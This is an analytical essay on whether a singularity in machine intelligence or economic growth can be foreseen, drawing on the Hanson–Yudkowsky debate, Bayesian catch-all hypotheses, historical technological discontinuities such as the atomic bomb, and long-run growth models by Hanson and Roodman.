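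Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence, and Yudkowsky's favoured route, direct coding, was as well known as emulation. So premise 2 does not depend on Hanson being right, and McAllister's "big if" was smaller than it looked. Even if Yudkowsky is right, people had described the change and a likely cause in advance, which nobody had done for the first replicator.

Hanson and Yudkowsky differed over how much else a forecaster could know. Hanson was willing to estimate the new rate of growth, while Yudkowsky doubted that even a perfect reasoner could work out in advance how long an AI would take to solve a given problem, since the answer might depend on possibilities nobody has yet explored. A person can therefore foresee that a singularity will happen, and by what route, while knowing little about its speed or consequences. McAllister's argument is convincing about the event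 and the route, but it applies much less to the consequences, which worried Yudkowsky.

### How much probability is "significant"?

McAllister wrote at one point that Hanson's models "predict" a singularity, and at another that they may give it "some significant probability". These conditions are very different, because a model that gives emulation a 20 percent chance within some period includes it as a possibility without predicting it.

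The comparison should assume that a singularity occurs, as an invented example helps to show. Suppose a forecaster gives known routes a 20 percent chance of causing a singularity this century and unlisted routes 5 percent, counting only whichever comes first so that the two don't overlap. The chance of a singularity is then 25 percent. If one occurs, the chance that it is of a foreseen kind is 20/25, or 80 percent. If known routes had a 1 percent chance instead, it would be 1/6, or about 17 percent. In general, if K is the probability of a known route and U that of an unlisted one, the chance that a singularity is of a foreseen kind, given that one occurs, is K/(K + U).

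| Known routes | Unlisted routes | Any singularity | Known kind, if one occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| 1% | 5% | 6% | about 17% |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% | about 91% |

All of these figures are illustrative. The chance of surprise depends on the ratio of K to U, not on the size of K alone. If K is 30 percent, which is a significant probability, there is still an even chance of surprise if unlisted routes are just as likely. If K is only 1 percent, surprise is improbable if unlisted routes have a tenth of that probability.

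How well the comparison with the origin of life holds is therefore a matter of degree. Suppose that a singularity has a 90 percent chance of starting in one place if it comes by an unlisted route, and a 10 percent chance if it comes by a known one. Using the first row's figures, the overall chance of a local start is 0.8 × 10 percent plus 0.2 × 90 percent, or 26 percent. Using the second row's, it is about 77 percent. But if known routes have a 60 percent chance of a local start, the first row gives 66 percent. So where known routes are much more likely, a forecaster would learn more from studying how they would unfold than from refining the estimate for unlisted ones.

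### Putting a number on the unlisted

U is hard to estimate. Hanson's November 2008 list of common ground named two feasible approaches and gave no figure for anything else. Having two categories, "known" and "unlisted", doesn't justify giving each half the probability. Yudkowsky tells of a man who made the same mistake about a new Australian lottery, putting his chances at fifty-fifty because he would either win or not.

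Statisticians met the same difficulty long before this debate. Probabilities must add up to one across all the possible explanations of some data, but nobody can list them all. *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reprints an exchange about this, first published in 1962, between the statisticians Barnard, Savage and Lindley. Savage proposed completing any list with "something else". His example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. The obvious answers are all temperatures, but californium might instead turn straight into gas or soften like glass. Savage thought the probability of "something else" was poorly defined but usually very small. Barnard asked how anyone could work out the chance that a penny lands heads if the true explanation is "something else". When Lindley called the leftover probability ε, a letter mathematicians use for tiny quantities, Barnard pointed out that it "may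 be anything up to 1" and that the choice of letter had emotional significance.

Philosophers call this leftover option the catch-all hypothesis. Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, describes it as the combination of every hypothesis that nobody has yet conceived. A forecaster needs both its prior probability, which corresponds to U, and its likelihood, which is the probability of a given piece of evidence if the catch-all is true. Salmon calls the likelihood "utterly intractable" because estimating it would mean predicting the future history of science.

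This affects premise 1 directly. The claim that an unforeseen singularity would probably start in an obscure place is an estimate of a likelihood given the catch-all, as was the invented 90 percent above. The origin of life may be the best evidence available, but it is a single case of an unlisted route and cannot support a figure like 90 percent.

Salmon's remedy is to compare only theories that people have already conceived. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of each theory as a fraction, and all the fractions have the same denominator, which includes the catch-all. Dividing one by another removes it:

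P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) × P(E | T₁)] / [P(T₂) × P(E | T₂)]

Here T₁ and T₂ are the theories and E is the evidence. Hanson and Yudkowsky could have used this ratio to compare emulation with direct coding without considering unlisted routes. But McAllister's question requires comparing known routes with unlisted ones, so the catch-all is one side of the ratio and does not cancel.

Salmon's own historical example shows the danger of forgetting alternatives outside the comparison. Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, which Copernicus's theory predicted and Ptolemy's ruled out. Someone who knew only those two theories would have concluded that Copernicus was right. But Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth, predicted the phases just as firmly. Similarly, evidence that direct coding is hopeless would make emulation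 more likely relative to direct coding, but would not show that emulation was likely to come first.

In *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, Rowbottom turns this into a general challenge. The philosopher Kyle Stanford had argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their best theories. Rowbottom asks what entitles anyone to move from "best supported among the theories we have thought of" to "well supported", a challenge that doesn't assume the pattern will continue. He also applies the problem to models. Physicists needed over a century after Newton to learn how much classical mechanics could predict, because they first had to invent better ways of applying it. Forecasters may likewise have emulation on their list of routes to a singularity and still lack the model they would need to predict what a society of emulations would do.

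A small U is also no reason to ignore unlisted routes, as the title of *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) suggests. In the illustrative case of 20 percent for known routes and 5 percent for unlisted ones, the odds favour known routes by four to one. If something then happened that was 50 times as probable on an unlisted route as on a known one, the odds would become 50 to 4 in favour of unlisted routes, and the chance of a known route would fall from 80 percent to about 7 percent.

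Some philosophers conclude that nobody should give the catch-all a definite probability, or any probability. Others restrict their calculations to the options under discussion. De Canson disagrees with both groups in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* and argues that catch-alls are not defective. She holds that people who think of a new possibility divide up one they already had. Her example is a person with a wrapped book who thinks it must be a novel or poems. Realizing that the poems could be in verse or prose divides "poems" in two, while hearing of short stories for the first time divides the catch-all.

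Whether a route to a singularity counts as foreseen therefore depends heavily on how broadly we label the known routes. If "direct coding" is taken in the broadest sense, it includes almost any future method of programming a mind, and U shrinks towards zero. If it includes only methods that programmers could have specified in 2008, a method invented later counts as an unlisted route. Hanson thought direct coding would need a few big insights that nobody had yet had. With a broad label, it is easy to say that forecasters foresaw the singularity, but they foresaw very little about it. Emulation is the better case for McAllister because its description is quite specific.

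The date of the list also matters. If somebody describes a new route tomorrow and moves 3 of the 5 percentage points to the known side, the chance that a singularity is of a known kind rises from 80 to 92 percent, although nothing else has changed.

One remaining source of evidence about U would be a record of how often earlier breaks came by routes that someone had already described. It could replace the invented 5 percent with a rough estimate, once people had agreed which breaks were similar enough to count. Salmon mentions that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach wanted to get prior probabilities in a similar way, from how often similar hypotheses had succeeded, although Salmon did not find his case convincing.

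## Have large breaks in technology been foreseen?

In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed using exact calculation for problems like a Moon rocket and past results for familiar kinds of project. For cases where the causes behind a pattern have changed, he proposed the weak inside view, which means reasoning from causes to a rough conclusion.

The right forecasting method depends on how far ahead the forecast reaches. In 2008 Yudkowsky said he would not bet against someone who extended Moore's Law to 2015, but he objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligence, when human engineers would no longer be doing the work. He added that a trend can fail even when its causes stay the same, as house prices had recently shown.

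Yudkowsky wondered which method had done better in cases where one person extended a trend past a change in its causes and another reasoned from the causes to a different conclusion. He found it "kinda hard to think of what that historical case would be", but said he might just not know enough history. This was a serious gap, because without such cases nobody can say how often the weak inside view works. The atomic bomb is a good candidate because physicists wrote down what they expected and the record of explosive power goes back about a thousand years.

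### Forecasts of the atomic bomb

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. If each reaction releases neutrons that set off more than one further reaction, the number of reactions grows exponentially. According to a story that *Failures in technology forecasting?* examines, Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine" the day before.

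*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) dates the later steps. In December 1938 the chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei by neutrons. The news became public in January 1939, and Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of each other. By the end of April, Joliot-Curie's team had published measurements showing that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and the New York Times had run an article on large fission explosions. Experts still disagreed. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked for a number, said 10 percent. Readers commenting on *Failures in technology forecasting?* disagree about whether his estimate counts as a mistake.

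Early in 1940, Frisch and Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out what a uranium bomb would do. *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* begins its technical argument with the reasons for doubting that such a bomb would work. Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons. Slowing the neutrons down makes fission more likely, but each one then takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to hit a nucleus, so the uranium would expand and let the neutrons escape after releasing only about as much energy as an ordinary explosive.

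They therefore considered nearly pure uranium-235, in which fast neutrons would be enough. A fast neutron, moving at 10⁹ cm per second, would travel about 2.6 cm before splitting a nucleus, so each generation would last 2.6 billionths of a second. Assuming that each neutron would produce two more, they estimated that the number of neutrons would grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 4 billionths of a second. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about e⁵⁶ atoms, and one neutron could have that many descendants in about 56 × 4 = 224 billionths of a second. Frisch and Peierls forecast an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite, or several thousand tons from a 5 kg bomb.

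Frisch and Peierls named one uncertainty, the critical size below which no explosion can happen, and estimated it at about 600 grams. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern figure as about 46 kg and explains that they had overestimated how readily neutrons split uranium-235.

The MAUD Committee (1941), which examined the idea of a uranium bomb for the British government, began with "more skepticism than belief". It concluded that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences (November 1941) wrote that fission explosives might become the main factor in military action within a few years. *New report* (2015), from MIRI, the AI research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, credits Szilard with similarly predicting bombs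 thousands of times more powerful than existing ones.

The first atomic bomb test, Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945. Six days earlier, the most probable yield was set at 4,000 tons of TNT, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*. OSTI's *The Trinity Test*, a US Department of Energy history, gives the actual yield as 21,000 tons. Hutterer (2022), in *Revising Trinity*, reports a newer analysis of glass from the site that puts it at 24,800 tons, give or take 2,000. The uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later yielded 15,000 tons, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2026). The forecast made before Trinity was therefore too low, and the MAUD Committee had expected a bomb about a year and a half too early.

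### What the trend would have predicted

A forecaster could instead have extended the trend in explosive power per kilogram. Relative to TNT, it rose from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). At that rate, one doubling every 500 years, it would have risen by less than 1 percent between 1939 and 1945. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki, was about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 doublings, or some 5,600 years at the old rate. The research group AI Impacts used more detailed data in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* and got about 7,000 years. Other ways of fitting the trend still gave more than 3,000.

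This looks like the case Yudkowsky could not think of. Frisch and Peierls's causal forecast of 1940 was about 15 times too low for the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, while the trend was more than 2,000 times too low for Fat Man. This clearly favors causal reasoning but only modestly supports the weak inside view, because Frisch and Peierls could use measured quantities and well-established physics. Their method was closer to planning a Moon rocket than to imagining a self-improving AI.

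A forecaster in 1940 would have needed to know which physicists to believe, because other able physicists also reached wrong conclusions from much the same physics. The MAUD Committee thought any capable physicist would think of its approach. But Ord reports that the American programme did not consider a fast-neutron uranium bomb for two years, until the British explained it, and that the German programme apparently never did.

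The bomb was an abrupt advance partly because nuclear reactions release so much energy. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, gives about 80 million megajoules per kilogram for uranium and 4.6 for TNT. But a new power source can start out weak. The first jet cars to beat piston-engined ones, for example, were only a little faster. Grace suggested that critical mass made the difference, since a bomb with too little uranium does not explode at all. A commenter objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. A badly made one can fizzle, and the United States later built one with a yield of only 10 tons. The objection is sound, and the memorandum's slow-neutron calculation supports it. Physics made a large jump possible, but the bomb's designers also had little reason to spend so much on a weak weapon.

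The first atomic bombs may not have been a jump in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, while the same energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs. The comparison is rough, because the figure for TNT leaves out the rest of the bomb. The MAUD Committee had expected atomic bombs to be considerably cheaper for the energy released, but that drop in cost did not happen. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hardest for improvements there.

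### Ten jumps of a century or more

The bomb was one case in a wider search for sudden progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers collected about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on social media and searching for images of graphs with abrupt changes. They also offered $50 to $500 for good examples, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. They then looked for measures with enough historical data, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, and ended up with 38 trends.

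The researchers measured each jump by how long the old trend would have taken to produce it. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later a new machine reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of earlier progress, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if one of them judged it a clear departure from an established trend.

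AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts 88 jumps of more than ten years, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC
- the steamship Great Eastern, 1858
- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866
- the Paris Gun, 1918
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919
- the George Washington Bridge, 1931
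- the atomic bomb, 1945
- the intercontinental missile, 1957
- the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987

AI Impacts did not record which of these jumps people had expected, but the answer is clear for some of them from Grace's histories. Between 1857 and 1866, Cyrus Field led five attempts to lay a transatlantic cable, and he and his backers knew that a telegraph would carry messages faster than a ship. The Daily Mail had offered a prize for a transatlantic flight before the First World War interrupted the contest. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not break the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

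The intercontinental missile is the best example of a jump that somebody could have calculated in advance. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it is going fast enough when its engines stop. Grace's rough figure for the Atlantic is 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft that could make the crossing in 1945 flew at 288 knots. The speed record was therefore almost certain to leap when rockets first managed the distance, and anyone following their steady improvement could have predicted this. The Soviet R-7 travelled at about 10,000 knots in 1957, a jump of about 500 years of progress. Grace does not name anyone who forecast the jump, so the case shows only that it was foreseeable.

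These ten events are a poor basis for estimating how often breaks come by known routes. Most were deliberate projects, and every deliberate project has at least one person who described it beforehand, sometimes only shortly before, so the estimate would make known routes look very common. Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum roughly five years before Trinity, and Field's first attempt came a year before his first success. Neither is evidence that people can foresee a break several decades away.

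### A theory that ruled out the truth

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance below a threshold temperature. Physicists did not expect superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, because they understood the accepted explanation, BCS theory (1957), to rule it out. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic, LaBaCuO₄, with a threshold of around 30 K, and in 1987 they found that the threshold of a related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, was above 90 K.

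The first ceramic superconductor surprised people mainly because it exceeded the limit that BCS theory was thought to set. The old trend would have reached its temperature around 2012, so by AI Impacts' calculation it came 26 years early, but earlier progress had been so uneven that Grace does not count it as a clear break. The second ceramic was a jump of 140 years on the same measure. The trend was a better guide than the supposed limit, because it at least predicted that the record would eventually pass that limit. Even so, BCS theory had far more evidence behind it than any account of self-improving AI had in 2008.

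### What the sample leaves out

The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. They found a large, robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, and they treat this figure as a loose upper bound. In a comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a participant in the study describes the 32 percent as the share of strong candidates that survived the final checks. We can infer almost nothing from it about how common jumps are in technology as a whole.

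The choice of measure also affects the count. Four of the ten events set speed records for crossing the Atlantic, and a new kind of vehicle or cable does not register on that measure until it can cross the whole ocean. The assumed shape of the trend can matter even more. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date.

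More important for Yudkowsky's question, a study of jumps that happened also leaves out jumps that people predicted from a causal model but that never came. Without those failures, nobody can work out how often such predictions are right, even with an example as impressive as the atomic bomb.

The study also measures sudden jumps in level, whereas a singularity in Hanson's sense is a change in the rate of growth. Grace noticed a sharp change of rate in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump, though she presents this as a quick observation. The rate can also change without a clear jump in level. After the invention of printing, the doubling time for book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43, but AI Impacts found no robust jump in the number of books.

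### Foreseen and abrupt

In the table, "foreseen" means that people predicted the change from its causes or could have predicted it by extending its own trend. "Abrupt" means that the change clearly departed from that trend.

| | Abrupt | Not clearly abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseen** | **Atomic bomb, 1945.** Frisch and Peierls forecast a bomb equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite in 1940. Power per kilogram jumped by about 7,000 years of earlier progress. | **Computer chess, 1984–2018.** The best program's rating never ran more than ten years ahead of its trend. |
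| **Not foreseen** | **YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987.** It superconducts at about three times the supposed limit, a jump of 140 years. | **LaBaCuO₄, 1986.** It surprised theorists, but its threshold was not clearly outside the uneven earlier trend. |

The two cases on the right are less certain. The evidence on chess is that the curve was smooth, not that someone published a forecast in 1984. LaBaCuO₄ would count as abrupt under a looser test, since 26 years is well over AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Even a reliable curve may leave out what people most want to know. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that extending a steady line for a year or two often works, but points out that the height of the line doesn't show what will happen in the world when it gets there.

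Whether a break counts as foreseen also depends on the date and on who is forecasting, though foresight doesn't make the break any smaller. In 1932 the atomic bomb's jump in explosive power would have counted as unforeseen. By May 1939 a newspaper reader could have known that large fission explosions might be possible, and a year later Frisch and Peierls had roughly estimated their size.

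## Do long-run growth models already predict a much faster era?

The atomic bomb and the ceramic superconductors were breaks in single technologies. Hanson's forecast of a new growth era concerns world output, on which a single invention rarely has a visible effect. McAllister's second premise was that Hanson's models predict an abrupt change through a known process. The growth record could support the prediction of an abrupt change without showing that it would come through a known process.

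### Fitting two million years of growth

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) starts from the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world product, the market value of everything people produce. Economists have direct estimates only for the last century or two, so De Long worked out earlier values from population figures, using a rough link between population growth and income per person in poor societies. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points.

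Other researchers had fitted such data with a hyperbola, but Hanson modelled history as a few modes of growth, each with its own constant doubling time. A faster mode starts tiny, grows unnoticed inside the older economy and eventually dominates it. His simplest version adds the modes together. With four modes, its average error was 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004.

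One of the four modes doubled every 58 years and was hard to interpret. It seemed to be there only because the Industrial Revolution was more gradual than a simple sum allows. Hanson therefore tried a more flexible formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x is the contribution of the old mode, y is the contribution of the new one, and a controls how abruptly the new mode replaces the old. If a is 1, C is the sum of x and y. If a is very large, C is the larger of the two, and the switch is instant. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the growth rates of x and y, with a weight of yᵃ/(xᵃ + yᵃ) on the new mode. When a is small, this weight rises slowly even if y is growing far faster than x.

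In the best fit, the parameter *a* was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson interpreted this to mean that farming replaced hunting, since both needed the same land and labour, while industry and farming complemented each other. With these values, the weight on farming takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. The weight on industry takes more than 400 years, although the industrial mode doubles 144 times as fast as farming.

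In the CES fit, the Industrial Revolution is therefore unfinished. Its halfway point falls in 2020, and industrial growth eventually doubles the economy every 6.3 years, compared with about every 15 years in the economy Hanson was describing. That is growth of more than 11 percent a year, which the world economy has never sustained.

| Era | Doubling time, sum of four modes | Doubling time, CES fit | Doubling time, 2008 article |
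|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 900 years |
| Unnamed mode | 58 years | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| Next era (forecast) | 0.05 to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | a week to a month |

### From past eras to the next one

Hanson forecast the next era by assuming that growth would speed up by about as much as in earlier transitions, after the economy had grown by a similar amount. He also counted the growth of animal brains, the largest of which doubled in size every 34 million years, as an earlier mode. In the CES fit, each mode doubled roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. Dividing the latest mode's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next era.

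Hanson's "remarkably precise estimate" gets its precision from the choice of formula. The sum of four modes fits the past almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7, but its forecasts range from under three weeks to four years. The four-mode sum includes two smaller speed-ups, into and out of the 58-year mode, which the CES fit merges into one.

Hanson also tested both formulas on data ending in 1900. The sum of four modes predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES formula, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the industrial transition about 40 years too late. This is a useful test of forecasting within an era, but industry was already growing quickly by 1900. A harder test would have used data ending before the Industrial Revolution, when the record contained only one change of economic mode.

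Hanson's forecast changed several times. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 message to a mailing list, he wrote that a faster mode might arrive within 50 years or so, with a doubling time between one month and four years. His March 2000 message *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* described the revised paper as basically predicting a "singularity" in the next century. The abstract of the December version, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), is more cautious, calling the evidence only weakly suggestive. Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) used a separate model, based on the supply of investment capital, and put the switch to fast growth about a century and a half away.

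Hanson gave a simpler version in the 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum. Growth had become about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. The economy had doubled nine times under hunting, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry. If eras last a similar number of doublings, the next transition was overdue. Hanson wrote that if that transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

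The article's range of "a week to a month" does not follow from its printed figures. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks. Hanson probably used the 6.3-year doubling time from the CES fit instead, which gives 38 days and 9 days. That would mix two models, because the factor of 60 comes from dividing 900 years by 15, while the CES fit has its own factor of 144.

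The date has a similar problem. Hanson wrote that if the industrial era lasts 16 doublings, as the era of brain growth did, the next transition should come by around 2075. But six more doublings at 15 years each would take until 2098. The earlier paper had reached 2072 on the same assumption by using the CES fit, in which growth keeps accelerating during this century. These discrepancies affect the forecast's details more than its main claim, since a doubling time of three months would still be a drastic change.

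### A forecast without a cause

The growth series contains no information about computers, scanners or neurons, so Hanson could have drawn and extended the same curve if nobody had ever thought of emulation. In the magazine article, he forecast the speed-up first and then asked what innovation could cause it.

Hanson argued separately that farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction are each too small a part of a rich economy for an improvement in one of them to speed up the whole. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly reduce the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10 percent of US output. Wages, however, account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a substitute for human labour could affect almost everything. This is a good reason to look at machine intelligence, but it is based on the present structure of the economy, and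 Hanson needed another argument to prefer emulation to other kinds of machine intelligence.

The growth series is therefore evidence for a new era, but not for emulation as its cause. It bears on the total chance of a singularity, K + U, where K covers known routes and U covers unlisted ones. McAllister's question depends on the ratio of K to U, which the series leaves open.

If anything, the earlier transitions are precedents for a cause that nobody has listed. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes the agricultural and industrial revolutions as hardly foreseen. An observer in 1400 who had Hanson's series could have expected faster growth, but would have had little reason to expect it from factories and steam engines. This is weak evidence about the present, because many more people are now trying to describe possible causes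 in advance. But someone who trusts the series because the next transition should resemble the last two cannot easily ignore that nobody named the cause of either one beforehand.

Hanson suggested a way to connect the trend with a cause. If a new mode begins as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy, researchers could look for activities already growing at the future rate. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world product took about a century to double. An observer in 1800 might have guessed from this that science was connected to the next era. Hanson offered this pattern only as weak evidence, and most fast-growing activities slow down once the size of the economy limits them. Computer hardware was the obvious candidate in 2000, but it doubled every one to two years, far slower than the doubling time of weeks he was forecasting.

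In the comments on Yudkowsky's post about the weak inside view, one side complains that the other is "just extending the same graph on outward". Another comment suggests that the internet might already be the next shift, and that anyone who looked closely could find many more than four shifts, such as the evolution of multicellular life. Both comments identify real gaps. Without an explanation of what caused the earlier shifts, it is hard to say which events belong in the series.

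Hanson put the chance that the series would fail at between a quarter and a half, so he was moderately confident that it would continue roughly as before. In the exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky had asked about a next era that was too fast, too slow or not exponential at all, so Hanson's figure for failure includes some outcomes that would still count as a singularity.

### Growth that speeds up as it goes

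Roodman, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, used a single equation for the whole of history instead of a series of eras. Leaving out random shocks, it is:

growth rate = s × yᴮ + δ

Here y is world product, s measures how strongly output feeds back into growth, and δ allows for decay. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, and output reaches infinity on a definite date.

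Such equations have a poor reputation because of a 1960 article in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. They fitted one to 2,000 years of population data and found that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000), Johansen and Sornette found that population and economic output both fitted a singularity at 2052, give or take ten years.

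Roodman's main improvement was in how his model handles chance. Earlier researchers usually fitted a smooth curve and treated the gaps between the curve and the data as errors. In Roodman's model, a shock such as an epidemic changes the size of the economy and therefore all its later growth. The model gives a probability distribution for output at each date, so he could check how surprising each observation was.

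Using data from 10,000 BC onwards, Roodman estimated B at 0.55. At that value, each doubling of output makes the economy grow about 46 percent faster, so the next doubling takes about 68 percent as long. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019. If the next doubling took 13 years, the one after it 9, and so on, output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model, which predicted faster growth than the world has recently had, put the median date at 2047.

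This date is fairly stable under some changes to the data but not others. Including rough figures back to 1 million BC moved it to 2041, and also using annual instead of ten-yearly data after 1950 moved it to 2060. With De Long's series up to 2000, the median was 2022, which has also passed. When Roodman fitted the model to population alone, he got 2175. When he fitted it to output per person, the typical simulated history exploded by 6600 BC, so the model clearly does not describe that quantity.

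The model also fits the modern period poorly. Growth was unexpectedly high during the first century of industrialization, and since 1960 it has fallen further and further below what the model predicts. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-term pattern.

This slowdown is a problem for Roodman's model, in which growth should have been rising all along. It is also a problem for Hanson's preferred CES fit, which treats the industrial transition as incomplete. By that fit's formula, world product should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it doubled. De Long's allowance for better and more varied products, which Roodman leaves out, may explain part of the gap, but not all of it. A simple sequence of eras does not have this problem, because growth is normally steady until the next transition,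 so a few decades of steady growth are not evidence against one.

Roodman's equation implies a chance of only about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that an explosion never happens. He does not take this literally, because output cannot become infinite and the model leaves out how people would respond to rapid change and how the economy uses up natural resources. When he allowed production to deplete resources in a simulation, output shot up and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. Compared with a forecast of continued growth at 2.5 percent or less, this raises the chance of both a much faster era and a collapse.

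Roodman points out that if each of Hanson's eras lasts for a similar number of doublings and grows much faster than the last, the eras become shorter and shorter. Continuing the series would therefore also lead to infinite output in a finite time. The two models differ mainly in whether growth speeds up gradually or in steps, and so in how much warning people would get.

### The missing link to population

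*A note on historical economic growth* gives a fairly simple explanation of accelerating growth, a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. It describes past data as a reasonable but ambiguous match for this pattern.

Higher output no longer leads to faster population growth. As countries became richer, parents had fewer children, and the world average fell from almost five births per woman in the early 1950s to about two and a half in 2015–20. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. This could explain why economic growth stopped accelerating, and gives some idea of what might make it accelerate again.

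Roodman's more detailed model shows how much depends on this link. Output comes from technology, capital, workers and their skills, and part of it goes back into each of them. An exponent, φ, describes how the return on research spending changes as technology improves. The return stays the same at φ = 0, while at φ = −3 each doubling of technology cuts it to an eighth. With Roodman's illustrative values, the economy is still unstable, and capable of explosive growth, as long as φ is above −9. He estimates φ at about −3 from US data for 1930 to 2015.

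The result changes if the number of workers no longer depends on output. Repeating Roodman's calculation with a fixed workforce and his other values unchanged moves the threshold from −9 to about −1.6. The estimate of −3 then falls below the threshold instead of above it, so the test no longer indicates an explosion. These values are only illustrative, but they show that whether a model predicts runaway growth can depend on whether output produces more workers.

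Machines that could replace human workers would restore the link, because people can build machines out of output. This is the closest that any of the growth models comes to a specific cause, but it covers emulations, programmed AI and any other machine worker, including kinds that nobody has described yet. A much faster era is more likely if such machines arrive, but the models don't establish whether they will.

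### How soon might an era end?

Hanson's claim that a transition is overdue assumes that eras have a typical length, and two completed economic eras are too few to show that they do. A more cautious forecaster could assume that an era is equally likely to end in any doubling, but would have to estimate that probability from the record.

Suppose the forecaster starts with no strong opinion about that probability. The evidence consists of two completed eras, of nine and seven doublings, and a third that has lasted for ten. By a standard Bayesian calculation, the probability that the present era survives at least n more doublings is:

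(26 / (26 + n))²

In the formula, 26 is the total number of doublings observed, and the exponent is the number of transitions. At the recent pace of one doubling every 19 years or so, four more doublings would take until about the end of this century. The formula gives a 75 percent chance that the current era lasts that long and a 25 percent chance that a new one begins first. Including the brain era, with its 16 doublings, lowers the 25 percent to 24.

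On this calculation, the long industrial era is evidence that eras can be long, whereas Hanson took it as a sign that a change was due. The chance of a transition within the next two doublings is about 14 percent. To raise that to an even chance, a forecaster would need other evidence that is about six times as likely if a transition is that close as if it is not. The growth series does not provide such evidence, but progress in machine intelligence might.

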